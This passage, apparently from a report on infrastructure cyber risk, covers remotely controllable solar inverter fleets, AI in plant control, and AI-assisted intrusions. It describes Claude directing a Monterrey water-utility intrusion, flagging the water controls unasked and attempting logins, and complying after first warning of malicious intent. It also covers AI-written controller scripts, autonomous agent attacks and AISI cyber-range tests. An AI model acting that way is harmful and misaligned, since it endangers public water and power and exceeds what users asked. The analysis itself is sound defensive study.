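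Much of this help depends on a federal workforce that has shrunk. California's emergency services office told McLaughlin that federal cuts had weakened the partnerships and technical support that protect essential services. Officials in other states said they still couldn't see clearly what was happening inside local systems. Minnesota's IT teams worked with the affected towns during the attacks, but the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) cites experts who think funding isn't keeping up with the threat.

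Volunteers and industry groups are trying to fill some of the gap. Project Franklin, which the hacking conference DEF CON runs with the National Rural Water Association, sends volunteer experts to rural water utilities. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official who helps lead it, is also setting up a Water Watch Center to support small utilities through the security companies that already serve them. He says philanthropy can't pay for this work forever. WaterISAC wants to make membership cheaper for utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people, so that they hear about attacks before the news reports them.

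AI may also help defenders. With funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Braun's group and Vanderbilt University are working to train AI agents that defend water systems against intruders in real time. These agents could suit towns that will never have a security specialist on duty overnight. The towns would still need people who can run a pump by hand, and an agent that can change settings would itself need protection.

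CISA's first recommendation, to take controllers off the open internet, requires no AI and little equipment. But a utility that just unplugs the modem loses the remote monitoring that lets two people look after a whole town's water. To keep that monitoring safely, it has to buy a secure gateway and find someone to maintain it.

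## Solar inverters and the growth of remote control

Solar inverters turn the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and grids use. The world has almost 3,000 gigawatts of solar capacity, which supplies nearly 9 per cent of all electricity and could not work without inverters, according to the International Energy Agency's commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026). A waterworks can take its controllers off the open internet by buying its own gateway, but the owner of a solar roof often has less choice, because the inverter reports to servers that its manufacturer runs.

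Most modern inverters are online so that the maker can update their software and diagnose faults remotely. The phone apps that owners use to check their panels usually get their data from the maker's server, which keeps a connection open to each inverter. Anyone who controls the server may therefore be able to change the inverters' settings or switch them off. In DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026), Christoph Podewils, who heads a trade body for European solar manufacturers, said that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch". The switch has ordinary uses, such as safety and keeping the grid stable.

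### Inverters that stopped in November 2024

In November 2024, some solar inverters in the United States stopped working and showed an error message. The Chinese company Deye had made the hardware and software. Deye also makes inverters for an American brand, Sol-Ark, and accounts differ on which brand's units stopped. heise online's *Photovoltaics* describes them as Sol-Ark inverters, while BornCity's blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* describes them as Deye units that Sol-Ark had not supplied.

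A competitor, EG4 Electronics (2024), said that the messages referred to exclusivity agreements, which suggests a commercial dispute over who may sell which inverters where. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered the affected owners discounted replacements.

Deye told heise online that "a few inverters" in the United States had displayed a pop-up message and that it had not controlled any device remotely. BornCity reports that inverters without an internet connection kept working. If so, Deye's denial is hard to accept in full, because either a server sent a shutdown command or the inverters checked with a server and then stopped. But BornCity is a blog, and nobody has published how many inverters were affected or how long they were off.

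Someone with a legitimate connection apparently used it to cause this disruption against the customers' wishes, and none of the accounts mentions AI. The case suggests that remote disabling works in practice, but it doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same.

### Undocumented radios

In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts who take grid equipment apart to check its security had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. They had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The story, which TechCentral republished, relied on two unnamed people who would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined.

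The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "distorting and smearing" China's achievements. Huawei, the world's largest inverter supplier, declined to comment, and the story did not report that its products contained any of the parts. The US energy department said such functions "may not have malicious intent" but that buyers need to know about them.

The evidence is thin. The trade publication pv magazine could not verify the Reuters story (pv magazine, 2025, *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters*). The security expert Bruce Schneier called it "short on fact and long on innuendo" (Schneier, 2025, *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*). An unlisted radio can also have an innocent explanation, since manufacturers often use one circuit board in several products and leave some parts unused.

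Hidden radios would matter most at large solar farms, where utilities typically install firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China. A separate radio could bypass those firewalls. Home inverters that are already connected to their maker's server can be reached without any hidden part. That documented connection is the larger and better-established risk, whatever the experts found.

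### A fleet under one account

Most figures in this debate are based on who made the inverters, not who can control them. The European manufacturers' trade body estimates that over 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity uses inverters made in China, about 59 per cent of the 338 gigawatts Europe had at the end of 2024. Some of these inverters are offline, behind a firewall or managed by another company, so the share that Chinese makers can control remotely must be lower.

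*60 Hurts per Second*, by the security company Bitdefender, gives a better indication of remote management. It describes management platforms that coordinate about 195 gigawatts, which it puts at 20 per cent of the world's solar output. That would be about 6.5 per cent of the IEA's total of almost 3,000 gigawatts, though the platforms have probably grown as well.

The trade body also misleadingly compares its 200 gigawatts to more than 200 nuclear power plants, as in PV Tech's *ESMC calls for restriction of remote access to PV inverters from China*. Over a year, European solar panels produce roughly an eighth of their rated power, so 200 gigawatts of panels deliver about 25 gigawatts on average, which is closer to thirty large reactors. Their output is much higher on a sunny midday and drops to zero at night.

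What makes a fleet different from the same number of separate plants is that its inverters can all fail at once. Suppose a region has 1,000 solar plants of one megawatt each, and each is out of action 1 per cent of the time for reasons of its own. On average the region is missing

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 megawatts,

and it will rarely be missing more than 20. Now suppose the plants never fail by themselves but all depend on one server, which shuts them down 1 per cent of the time. The average loss is still 10 megawatts. But for 99 per cent of the time nothing is missing, and for the rest all 1,000 megawatts are. A grid operator who looked only at the average would see no difference.

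The intruders in Poland had to break into at least 30 wind and solar farms to cut them off. Someone who controlled an inverter maker's server would not have to repeat the work at each site and would need little knowledge of any one plant, because the inverters are built to carry out the server's commands. An AI that can act only over networks would therefore avoid two of the obstacles that protected other equipment. The maker's staff remain an obstacle, because they can take the server offline or restore it from a backup, and the company has strong reasons to do so quickly.

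Several things limit the damage to the grid. An inverter can't produce more power than its hardware and the sunshine allow. It also measures the grid's voltage and frequency itself and disconnects if either leaves a set range. That range is often a software setting, so someone with enough access may be able to change it, but larger plants often have a separate protective relay that the inverter maker cannot reach.

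Grid operators also keep reserves for the sudden loss of a large power station or connection, and these reserves work the same way whatever caused the loss. They help most if operators count a fleet of inverters under common control as one large power station when deciding how much to hold.

Using inverters from several makers also helps, because shutting down one maker's inverters leaves the others running. Huawei accounted for 29 per cent of global inverter shipments in 2022. But a mix of brands offers less protection than it seems to if several of them buy their software from the same company, as Sol-Ark did from Deye.

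The last limit is that people can disconnect inverters on site. An owner can unplug the internet connection or switch the inverter off, and a solar farm can send a technician. But no utility has enough crews to visit every roof, so disconnecting a large rooftop fleet would depend on the owners, many of whom wouldn't know anything was wrong. If the intruder had only switched the inverters off, the inverters could restart once the maker regained control of its server. Recovery would take much longer if the intruder had damaged the inverters' software, because many might need to be repaired or replaced.

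DW found no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

### What governments have restricted

Lithuania acted first, restricting remote access instead of the equipment. In November 2024, its parliament voted 79 to 1 for a law meant to keep Chinese companies out of the control systems of solar farms, wind farms and batteries larger than 100 kilowatts, according to LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access* (2024). The country had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above that size. The law applies to companies from any country that Lithuania's security strategy lists as a threat, and covers switching equipment on or off and changing its output, according to ESMC's *Lithuanian Parliament bans remote access of companies from China*. New plants had to comply from May 2025 and existing ones from May 2026.

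Lithuanians may still buy and install Chinese inverters. pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* explains that the manufacturer can no longer update the inverters, maintain them or change their settings without involving a third party. This restricts the remote connection itself, but the third party then becomes a target. The law also leaves out ordinary homes. A household system might have a capacity of 8 kilowatts, far below the threshold, but 10,000 of them under one account would total 80 megawatts.

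In April 2026, the European Commission barred EU funding for solar, wind and storage projects that use inverters from "high-risk" countries (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). Of these, only China is a major supplier. Member states can still buy Chinese inverters with their own money, and existing ones can stay in operation.

The solar industry complained more about the Commission's process than its aim. SolarPower Europe, the industry's main trade body, said that the Commission had published no written justification, scope or impact assessment, and that this had already delayed projects (Norman, 2026, *EU’s Chinese inverter ban causing ‘deep uncertainty’ with lack of clarity*). A Commission spokesperson told S&P Global that work on the policy was "ongoing". The Commission still refused to move its 1 November deadline, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese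 power inverters* (2026).

The deadline has passed. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the restrictions to affect over 21 gigawatts of European inverter demand between 2027 and 2030, and to reduce new solar and storage installations in Central and Eastern Europe by at least 5 per cent, according to Energy Global's *EU inverter restrictions could cut forecast CEE solar and storage installations*. Twenty-one gigawatts is about a tenth of the Chinese-made inverter capacity already in Europe. The restrictions apply mainly to large, professionally run projects, which the IEA says have stringent cyber security, and leave out most rooftop systems.

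The EU may add further rules. *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes a September draft that would target individual companies rather than whole countries. *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) reports that in October an expert group advising the Commission recommended restricting high-risk suppliers in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in systems.

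The United States went further, at least in its formal rules. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices with communication functions, stopped approving new models of foreign-made inverters. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) cites a finding by national security agencies that remote connections "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters". The rule applies to any foreign-made inverter, even one from an American company, unless the government grants an exemption.

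Three weeks later, the FCC (2026) narrowed the rule to grid-connected inverters that can communicate remotely, because the failure of an off-grid inverter affects only its owner. It also exempted foreign models that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit. As DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026) points out, companies can still import and sell models that already had approval. Inverters already installed on roofs also remain in place, as in Europe.

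India has taken a milder approach. Since 2025, inverters in its rooftop subsidy scheme may send data only to servers in India.

Most of these rules respond to the fear that Beijing could order a Chinese manufacturer to switch off its customers' inverters, since Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. The rules do much less to protect against hackers or an AI acting on its own, because either could break into a European or American manufacturer's servers instead. PV Tech's *Lawmakers call for EU-wide Chinese inverter restrictions, decry ‘energy security risks’* mentions both the manufacturers' own cloud access and the danger of hackers getting into it. Limiting what any manufacturer's server can make an inverter do would help against both.

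Cost is a weak argument against replacing Chinese suppliers at large solar farms. The IEA estimates that using non-Chinese inverters adds just under 2 per cent to the total cost of such a project, though the figure is around 20 per cent for some types of home system.

### Counting what is exposed

Solar power is part of a wider move to remote control. A grid that once relied on a few staffed power stations now includes thousands of unstaffed sites. Many of them use cellular modems like those that intruders used to reach American waterworks in July 2026. Regulators sometimes require the connection. In Italy, plants above 100 kilowatts on the medium-voltage grid must let the grid operator control their output remotely, according to Grengy Solar's *Italian Solar Sector Gears Up For Cybersecurity Regulations On PV Systems* (2026). The operator needs this control because it can't balance a grid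 full of small plants by phoning each one.

Remote maintenance resembles the inverter fleets in that a vendor servicing turbines or pumps for hundreds of customers may be able to log in to all of their machines from one office. Customers can reduce the risk by opening the connection only when they have asked for help, recording what the technician does, and closing it afterwards. Some leave it open because this procedure is less convenient when a machine fails at night.

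Researchers measure exposure by sending a short request to millions of public internet addresses and recording which ones respond using a protocol common to industrial equipment. Even careful scans can produce counts that differ by a large factor, because the counts depend on which protocols the researchers include. For example, some surveys count the heating and ventilation controls of office buildings, while others count only equipment typical of factories and utilities.

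A longer survey can also count the same controller more than once. Suppose 1,000 controllers sit behind cellular modems whose addresses change every week. A scan on a single day finds 1,000 addresses, but a survey that collects every address it sees over four weeks finds 4,000. Some of the addresses that respond belong to decoys that security researchers have set up to attract hackers.

Scans also miss equipment. Many controllers may share one public address, and equipment on a private cellular network, like the one intruders used to reach the smaller Polish heating plant, doesn't appear at all. Nor does an inverter that contacts its maker's server but accepts no incoming connections. Most importantly, scan results seldom show whether a device runs a pump or only reads a thermometer, a difference that determined much of the damage in July. A rising count from the same survey is reasonable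 evidence that exposure is growing, but the totals are a poor measure of how much an intruder could control.

### AI in plants and control rooms

So far, AI in essential services seems to advise more often than it controls. The most detailed public description is in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries issued on 3 December 2025. It lists typical and potential uses but does not show how common each one is.

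Small predictive models trained on sensor data are the usual tool close to the equipment. They might warn that a bearing is wearing out or recommend a setting to an operator. Language models are mostly used in the office, on data that staff have exported from the plant. Some newer industrial controllers run small models themselves, for instance to balance loads or keep a process in a safe state. Vendors have also begun to build AI into their devices, and some of these devices need an internet connection to work.

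The agencies give the example of a system that predicts a generator's failure 30 days ahead. The system can read the plant's data but cannot send commands. A wrong prediction may lead the company to replace a part too early or miss a fault, but it doesn't change the generator's speed.

The agencies' advice would keep most AI in that position. They want plants to send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in. They also want a person involved before an AI changes how equipment runs, and a way to return to ordinary automation or manual operation if the AI fails. They advise owners to list every AI component, record each component's actions under its own identity, and insist on contracts that let them switch AI features off. The agencies wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

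The advice is voluntary and dates from a time when AI was much less capable. The agencies' main technical worry is that AI may be unreliable, for example because it invents facts or because the plant has changed since its training. They also warn that attackers could manipulate it, but they don't list the possibility that a capable AI might pursue aims its owner doesn't share. As AI becomes more reliable, the pressure to let it run equipment directly will grow, and the part of the advice based on unreliability will become less persuasive. The case for a human check and a manual fallback is just as strong for a competent AI with bad aims.

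Human checks can weaken over time. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may overlook problems it fails to detect and lose the skill to run equipment by hand. An operator who has approved 500 good recommendations in a row is unlikely to examine the next one closely.

### Handing over control

An AI that has been given control of a plant doesn't need to break in, and this is the route that the British summit paper of 2023 describes.

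Suppose a water company lets an AI run its pumps at the hours when electricity is cheapest. The AI has command from the first day, with the company's consent. This becomes seizure only if the company tries to take the pumps back and fails. In the first month, taking them back is easy, because the old control program is still installed and the operators remember the routine. After five years, the company may have removed the old program and let half the operators go. It would then have lost much of its ability to manage without the AI, even though the AI had done nothing hostile.

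Unlike an intruder, this AI never had to find a way in or stay hidden. But the company knows where the AI is and what it is connected to, and can set limits before giving it any control. For instance, the company could keep the pumps' hard limits in a separate controller that the AI can't change, and have staff run the station by hand one day a month.

When solar owners put their inverters online, they gave the maker a standing connection and, mostly without noticing, a form of control. The owners whose inverters stopped in November 2024 could do little except contact their dealer.

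### More software flaws, slow repairs

The number of recorded software flaws surged in 2026, but attackers exploited only a small share of them. Most flaws are hard to use, sit in products that few people have, or give an intruder nothing worth the effort. But if the number of flaws doubles and attackers still exploit one in a hundred, they have twice as many ways in. AI has become very good at finding flaws, which helps either attackers or defenders, depending on who acts on the finding first.

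Industrial operators are usually slow to install security updates. An office computer can update and restart overnight, but a controller that runs a treatment plant may have to wait until the plant next stops for maintenance, which can be a year away. Engineers also want to test the update first, because a faulty one could stop the plant just as an intruder could.

Distance adds to the delay. Suppose a utility has 400 controllers at remote sites and an update takes two hours at each, including the drive. Two technicians who can each spare ten hours a week would need

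400 × 2 ÷ 20 = 40 weeks.

If a serious new flaw appears every three months, utilities will never catch up on fixing them. They therefore often leave a flaw in place and try to use a gateway or a separate network to keep intruders away from the controller. This is sensible, but anyone who gets past that barrier may find old flaws still unfixed. Intruders often don't need a flaw at all. Some of the controllers attacked in July, for example, still had the manufacturer's password.

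The connection that makes a fleet of inverters a risk also lets the maker update the whole fleet in one night. When the FCC restricted foreign inverters, it issued a waiver so that already approved models could still receive software updates that protect consumers. Without the waiver, the rule could have left known flaws unfixed in inverters that will be on American roofs for years.

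## Monterrey and other intrusions in which AI did technical work

In the Ukrainian and Saudi intrusions, people did the technical work themselves. In January 2026, someone who had broken into the water utility serving Monterrey, in northern Mexico, used two commercial AI models for much of it. The intruder had not asked about the water controls, but one of the models identified a route towards them and tried to get in. It failed, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reached the controls.

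### An intruder with two AI models

The attack was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, recovered a large collection of material from the campaign and asked Dragos to study the part about the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them scripts that AI wrote.

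The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, run and correct the software for it. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the collected data and wrote reports on it in Spanish. According to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, Gambit counted thousands of these reports, some with plans for which internal systems to attack next.

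Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that Gambit found the attackers had broken into several of the organisations manually rather than with AI. The campaign yielded hundreds of millions of citizen records in total, more than Mexico has citizens, so many people must appear more than once.

Once inside the utility's office network, the intruder told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that connects the office computers to the water and drainage equipment and lets staff monitor and control it. Although nobody had given Claude any information about industrial systems, within hours of the break-in it had identified the server's purpose, rated it a valuable target because of its link to critical infrastructure, and recommended attacking it. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation and made two rounds of login attempts, which all failed. The intruder then turned to stealing data elsewhere,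 according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

The person therefore chose the utility, and the model picked out the water controls inside it. The intruder had access to office computers but not to any operational technology, and nothing physical changed.

The model's choice is weak evidence of independent purpose, because the intruder had asked for a survey of the network and pointing out the most valuable systems helped fulfil that request. But the intruder apparently wanted data and had shown no interest in pumps. A person who gives an AI agent a broad task may end up attacking equipment they never thought about.

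### What Dragos concluded

Dragos found that AI had made the work faster and reduced the expertise it required. Claude took hours to develop software that would normally have taken days or weeks, and it supplied the industrial knowledge that the intruder lacked. The methods were well known and publicly documented, and Dragos found no new way of attacking industrial equipment among them.

The larger worry is about numbers. Far more attackers know their way around office computers than around industrial equipment, as Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* points out, and AI may steer them towards the equipment. Suppose intruders get into the office networks of 1,000 utilities a year. In 20 cases they know enough to look for a way into the controls, and one attempt in ten succeeds, so they reach the controls of

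20 × 0.1 = 2 utilities.

Now suppose an AI model points out the way in all 1,000 cases. The new intruders are less skilled, so only one attempt in fifty succeeds. They still reach the controls of

1,000 × 0.02 = 20 utilities.

These figures are invented, and an attacker who reaches the controls won't necessarily do harm with them. But a large enough rise in attempts can lead to more successes, even if only a small share of attempts succeed.

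Ari Ben Am, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, went further, telling Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge". The Monterrey case doesn't support a claim that strong. Claude recognised an industrial system and read its documentation, which requires the easier part of the knowledge an attacker needs. It never got into the system, so the case provides no evidence that it could have run or damaged a pumping station. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) concludes more cautiously that AI lowers the barrier to targeting industrial equipment by speeding up existing methods.

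The failure isn't very reassuring either, because an ordinary login kept Claude out and a similar attempt might have succeeded at the American waterworks that still used default passwords in July.

The case also cannot show what newer models would do. GPT-4.1, one of the models involved, was several generations behind by the end of 2026, and both companies have since released far more capable models. A stronger model might have found another way in, or realised that repeated failed logins could alert the staff. It might also have refused to help. In *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Schneier quotes a news report that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. Tests on simulated industrial networks are better evidence of what current models can do once they are inside.

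### The companies behind the story

Nearly everything known about Monterrey comes from companies with something to sell. Gambit announced $61 million in funding about a week before it disclosed the campaign. Dragos concluded that utilities need more monitoring of their industrial networks, which is a service it sells. Its download page for the full study includes an invitation to see its product in action.

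Dragos also makes a stronger claim in its marketing than in its analysis. On another page, it advertises the study as one in which an AI "autonomously identified, assessed, and targeted industrial control systems". In the analysis, Dragos wrote that it was not seeing autonomous AI compromise or disrupt infrastructure. Both statements can be true, because the AI in Monterrey chose one target on its own in an attack that a person directed. But anyone who read only the advertisement would probably be misled.

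The main findings are still credible. A company that wanted only to frighten customers would be unlikely to stress that the attempt failed and that the methods were old. Anthropic also investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, which supports the claim that Claude was misused, but not the details about the water controls.

AI companies are a useful source because they can see how people use their models. OpenAI's 2024 statement about accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers drew on such evidence, and Anthropic warned of a state-linked espionage campaign in September 2025. But the companies choose what to publish, and they have an interest in showing that they caught the culprit and that the next model is safer. In response to the Mexican case, Anthropic said that its latest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, included tools to disrupt such activity. Companies also can't see what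 people do with freely downloadable models that they run on their own computers.

### Malware that could not have worked

In April 2026, the security company Darktrace published an analysis of ZionSiphon, malware whose unknown developers apparently wanted to sabotage Israeli desalination plants and raise the chlorine in the water to dangerous levels. The code contained political messages in support of Iran, the Palestinians and Yemen. Some coverage treated the malware as a serious threat.

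Dragos had already examined the malware in March. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* calls it "a poor attempt" at producing industrial malware with a language model. People chose the targets, and AI probably wrote much of the code. The code looked for programs and files that a desalination plant was supposed to have, but their names were fictional, and the model had most likely guessed them. The malware caused no physical changes, and Dragos thinks it could not have caused any.

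Darktrace had itself noticed that an error in target selection kept its sample from working, according to CyberScoop's *Dragos*, an article on the dispute. The disagreement was about how close the malware came to working. Dragos argued that correcting this error would only expose many others, and that a working version would take months of research and probably a break-in at the intended plant. It withheld the technical details to avoid helping the malware's developers, which makes its judgement harder to check. But Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* reached much the same conclusion, that the malware was a mock-up or a non-functional proof of concept. Nozomi also sells industrial security, so the two companies' agreement counts for more than either one's opinion.

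Dragos also complained that attention to ZionSiphon distracted water utilities from Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed group that has repeatedly broken into real infrastructure. This advice is not disinterested either, since Dragos tracks that group for its customers, but it is sensible. CyberScoop cites Dragos as saying that fewer than ten publicly known pieces of malware can threaten industrial control systems.

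In Monterrey, Claude was working in a real network, where it could learn from each failure, correct its software and try again. ZionSiphon's developers, by contrast, seem to have had no plant to test their code on, and perhaps no one who knew what a plant looks like inside. A better model would invent fewer file names, but it could not know the layout of a particular plant without seeing documents or systems from it. The attackers who caused the Ukrainian blackouts had to do the same sort of local study.

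### AI-written scripts for industrial controllers

The August 2026 warning described something between these cases. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) reported that unidentified attackers were using AI to write scripts for Siemens controllers and revise them quickly. Unlike the Monterrey attackers, these attackers had set out to reach industrial equipment. They looked for poorly protected controllers exposed to the internet, so owners' mistakes helped determine who became a target. They most often targeted manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

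According to the agencies, the attackers used AI to turn public information into working scripts. The agencies say this "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs. They expect that the attackers are studying their targets and practising for later disruption. They also say the attackers read data from controllers and wrote data to them, which implies they had access to at least some equipment. Writing data to a controller can change what a pump does, but the agencies describe no physical effect and suggest that the attackers may have been testing their abilities.

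This makes the August campaign technically closer to the equipment than the Monterrey intrusion, though the public knows much less about it. Siemens, the NSA and the White House did not respond to Greig's questions. The agencies have less to gain from alarm than a security company does, but outsiders can check very little.

Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that the activity was the first half of an attack and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". Dragos' view of ZionSiphon suggests otherwise, since it expects an attacker to need months to learn a particular plant. Both can be right about different targets. An attacker needs little study to stop a pump at a small waterworks with an exposed controller, as the attacks in July showed, but far more to change the chemistry of a large treatment plant without anyone noticing.

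Proctor also advised companies to plan for losing control of a controller, with the process running in a state that nobody in the control room can see.

### Switzerland's changing count

On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's cyber security agency, the NCSC, confirmed the country's first attacks with AI agents. The agents look for weaknesses, choose how to exploit them, evaluate the results and plan the next step, according to the agency's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. Some of the victims were operators of critical infrastructure. The numbers changed several times over the next two weeks.

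| Date | Confirmed cases | Successful attacks | Known targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November | Not published | All | Companies and infrastructure operators in at least two sectors |
| 26 November | 5 | 4 | Three infrastructure operators, two of them breached, and smaller companies |
| 2 December | 10 | 3 | Six cantonal authorities, two financial companies, an IT provider and an educational institution |
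| 7 December | 12 | 3, plus a paid security test | The same ten, and an organisation in the postal sector |

*Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave the November figures in a broadcast interview and said there had been no major outages. Nobody has explained why the count changed between the first notice and the interview. The December figures come from Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) and Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026).

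The number of successes fell from four to three even though the number of cases doubled, most likely because the later totals leave out the smaller companies. Inside IT describes all twelve reports as concerning critical infrastructure. If smaller companies were left out, the two infrastructure operators breached in November are among the three victims listed in December, which were a cantonal authority, an IT provider and an educational institution. None of these supplies electricity or water. Swiss reports had given power, drinking water and telecoms as examples of critical infrastructure, so a reader of the November headlines could easily have imagined more serious breaches.

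The reported success rate also fell from 100 per cent in the first notice to three in ten a week later. Victims are more likely to notice and report an attack that succeeded, so early counts tend to exaggerate how often attacks work, and later counts may too.

Only one victim is publicly known. The university in Lugano disclosed that attackers had taken the data of about 8,000 users in mid-November. Its operational director, Alan Valnegri, told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that an automated agent had apparently searched the network. Netzwoche reported that the system logs pointed to automation because the attacker had opened all the files at the same time. That is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of AI, since an ordinary script can do the same. The agency may have better evidence that it hasn't published.

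It isn't known who was behind the attacks or how they chose their victims. A person may have picked each organisation, or set an agent to search widely and attacked whatever targets it found. None of the published accounts describes a physical effect, and the agency's notice refers only to IT systems.

Schütz does not expect an "apocalypse" of attacks, though he says they are getting faster and more intense. He points out that an agent can't get into a system that has no flaws, but this is not very comforting because software has so many. The agency wants organisations to install critical updates on internet-exposed systems within 24 hours. Utilities can rarely update their controllers that fast, so the agency's advice to connect fewer systems to the internet is more useful to them.

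### Agents that work without a person at each step

Dragos wrote in spring 2026 that it was not seeing autonomous attacks on infrastructure, and the Monterrey intrusion was consistent with this because a person directed the work. By November, agents needed much less direction, at least on office computers. Italy's national incident response team observed agents that broke into a large number of systems within a few hours, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The agents ran in parallel, without human input, and adapted within seconds. Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which temporarily took internet-facing services offline.

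This is early evidence that an attacker with AI agents could hit many organisations at once without a large team. But it concerns ordinary computer systems, which vary less than most industrial sites.

Someone who wanted to break in presumably started the agents that the Italian team saw, but nobody had told the OpenAI models to attack Hugging Face. The model in Monterrey falls in between, because it carried out a person's task but chose a target the person had not mentioned.

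Investigators may struggle to tell these situations apart. A victim's logs record what an agent did on the network, not what anyone had told it to do. In Monterrey, investigators could establish who had suggested what only because Gambit recovered the attackers' files. Without those files, the attempts to get into the water controls would have looked like the work of someone whose goal from the start was the water supply.

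## Tests of AI models on simulated industrial networks

In January 2026, an ordinary login stopped Claude at the Monterrey water utility. By November, OpenAI's newest models could break into a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, had built and worked hard to secure. Simulated networks for testing attack and defence are called cyber ranges. In these tests a person tells the model to attack, so the results are evidence of what a model can do, whether someone directs it or it acts on its own, but poor evidence of what it would do unasked.

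The newest results come from tests on an office network. AISI's latest published result for industrial equipment seems to date from May 2026, and the models have improved a lot since then.

### A secured office network

AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional research company, not a power utility. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier simulated networks, but it planted none in Zero Energy and followed many standard defensive practices.

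GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The range took five months to build, and some coverage contrasted that with the fastest run, which took just over five hours. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) objects that this compares the time to build a test with the time to pass it. Nobody has published how long human attackers would need to pass this one.

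The models in AISI's ranges formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do there before. Dragos, by contrast, had found only well-known methods in Monterrey. The difference could matter for infrastructure because neighbouring plants may have quite different controls. A model that only repeats known techniques would often get stuck on unfamiliar equipment, while one that experiments might work out how it behaves.

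However, a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they began almost as if they had already broken in. The next version of AISI's test will treat attackers who start outside the network separately from those who start inside.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking ability, the top level on its scale. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Neither criterion requires knowledge of industrial equipment such as pumps or turbines. AISI says its results support the rating.

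A model that gets a perfect score on one range may still fail to break into other systems. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, or 38 per cent, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI plans to run other companies' models on Zero Energy. Until it does, there is no comparable result for Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

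### From three steps to the whole industrial range

AISI's early hacking tests were mostly puzzles adapted from public competitions. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these tests were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore built ranges in which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish.

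Two of the tests allow a comparison between office and industrial networks. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a weakly defended office network of about 20 machines. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with initial access to the network and usually can't try a step until it has completed the one before.

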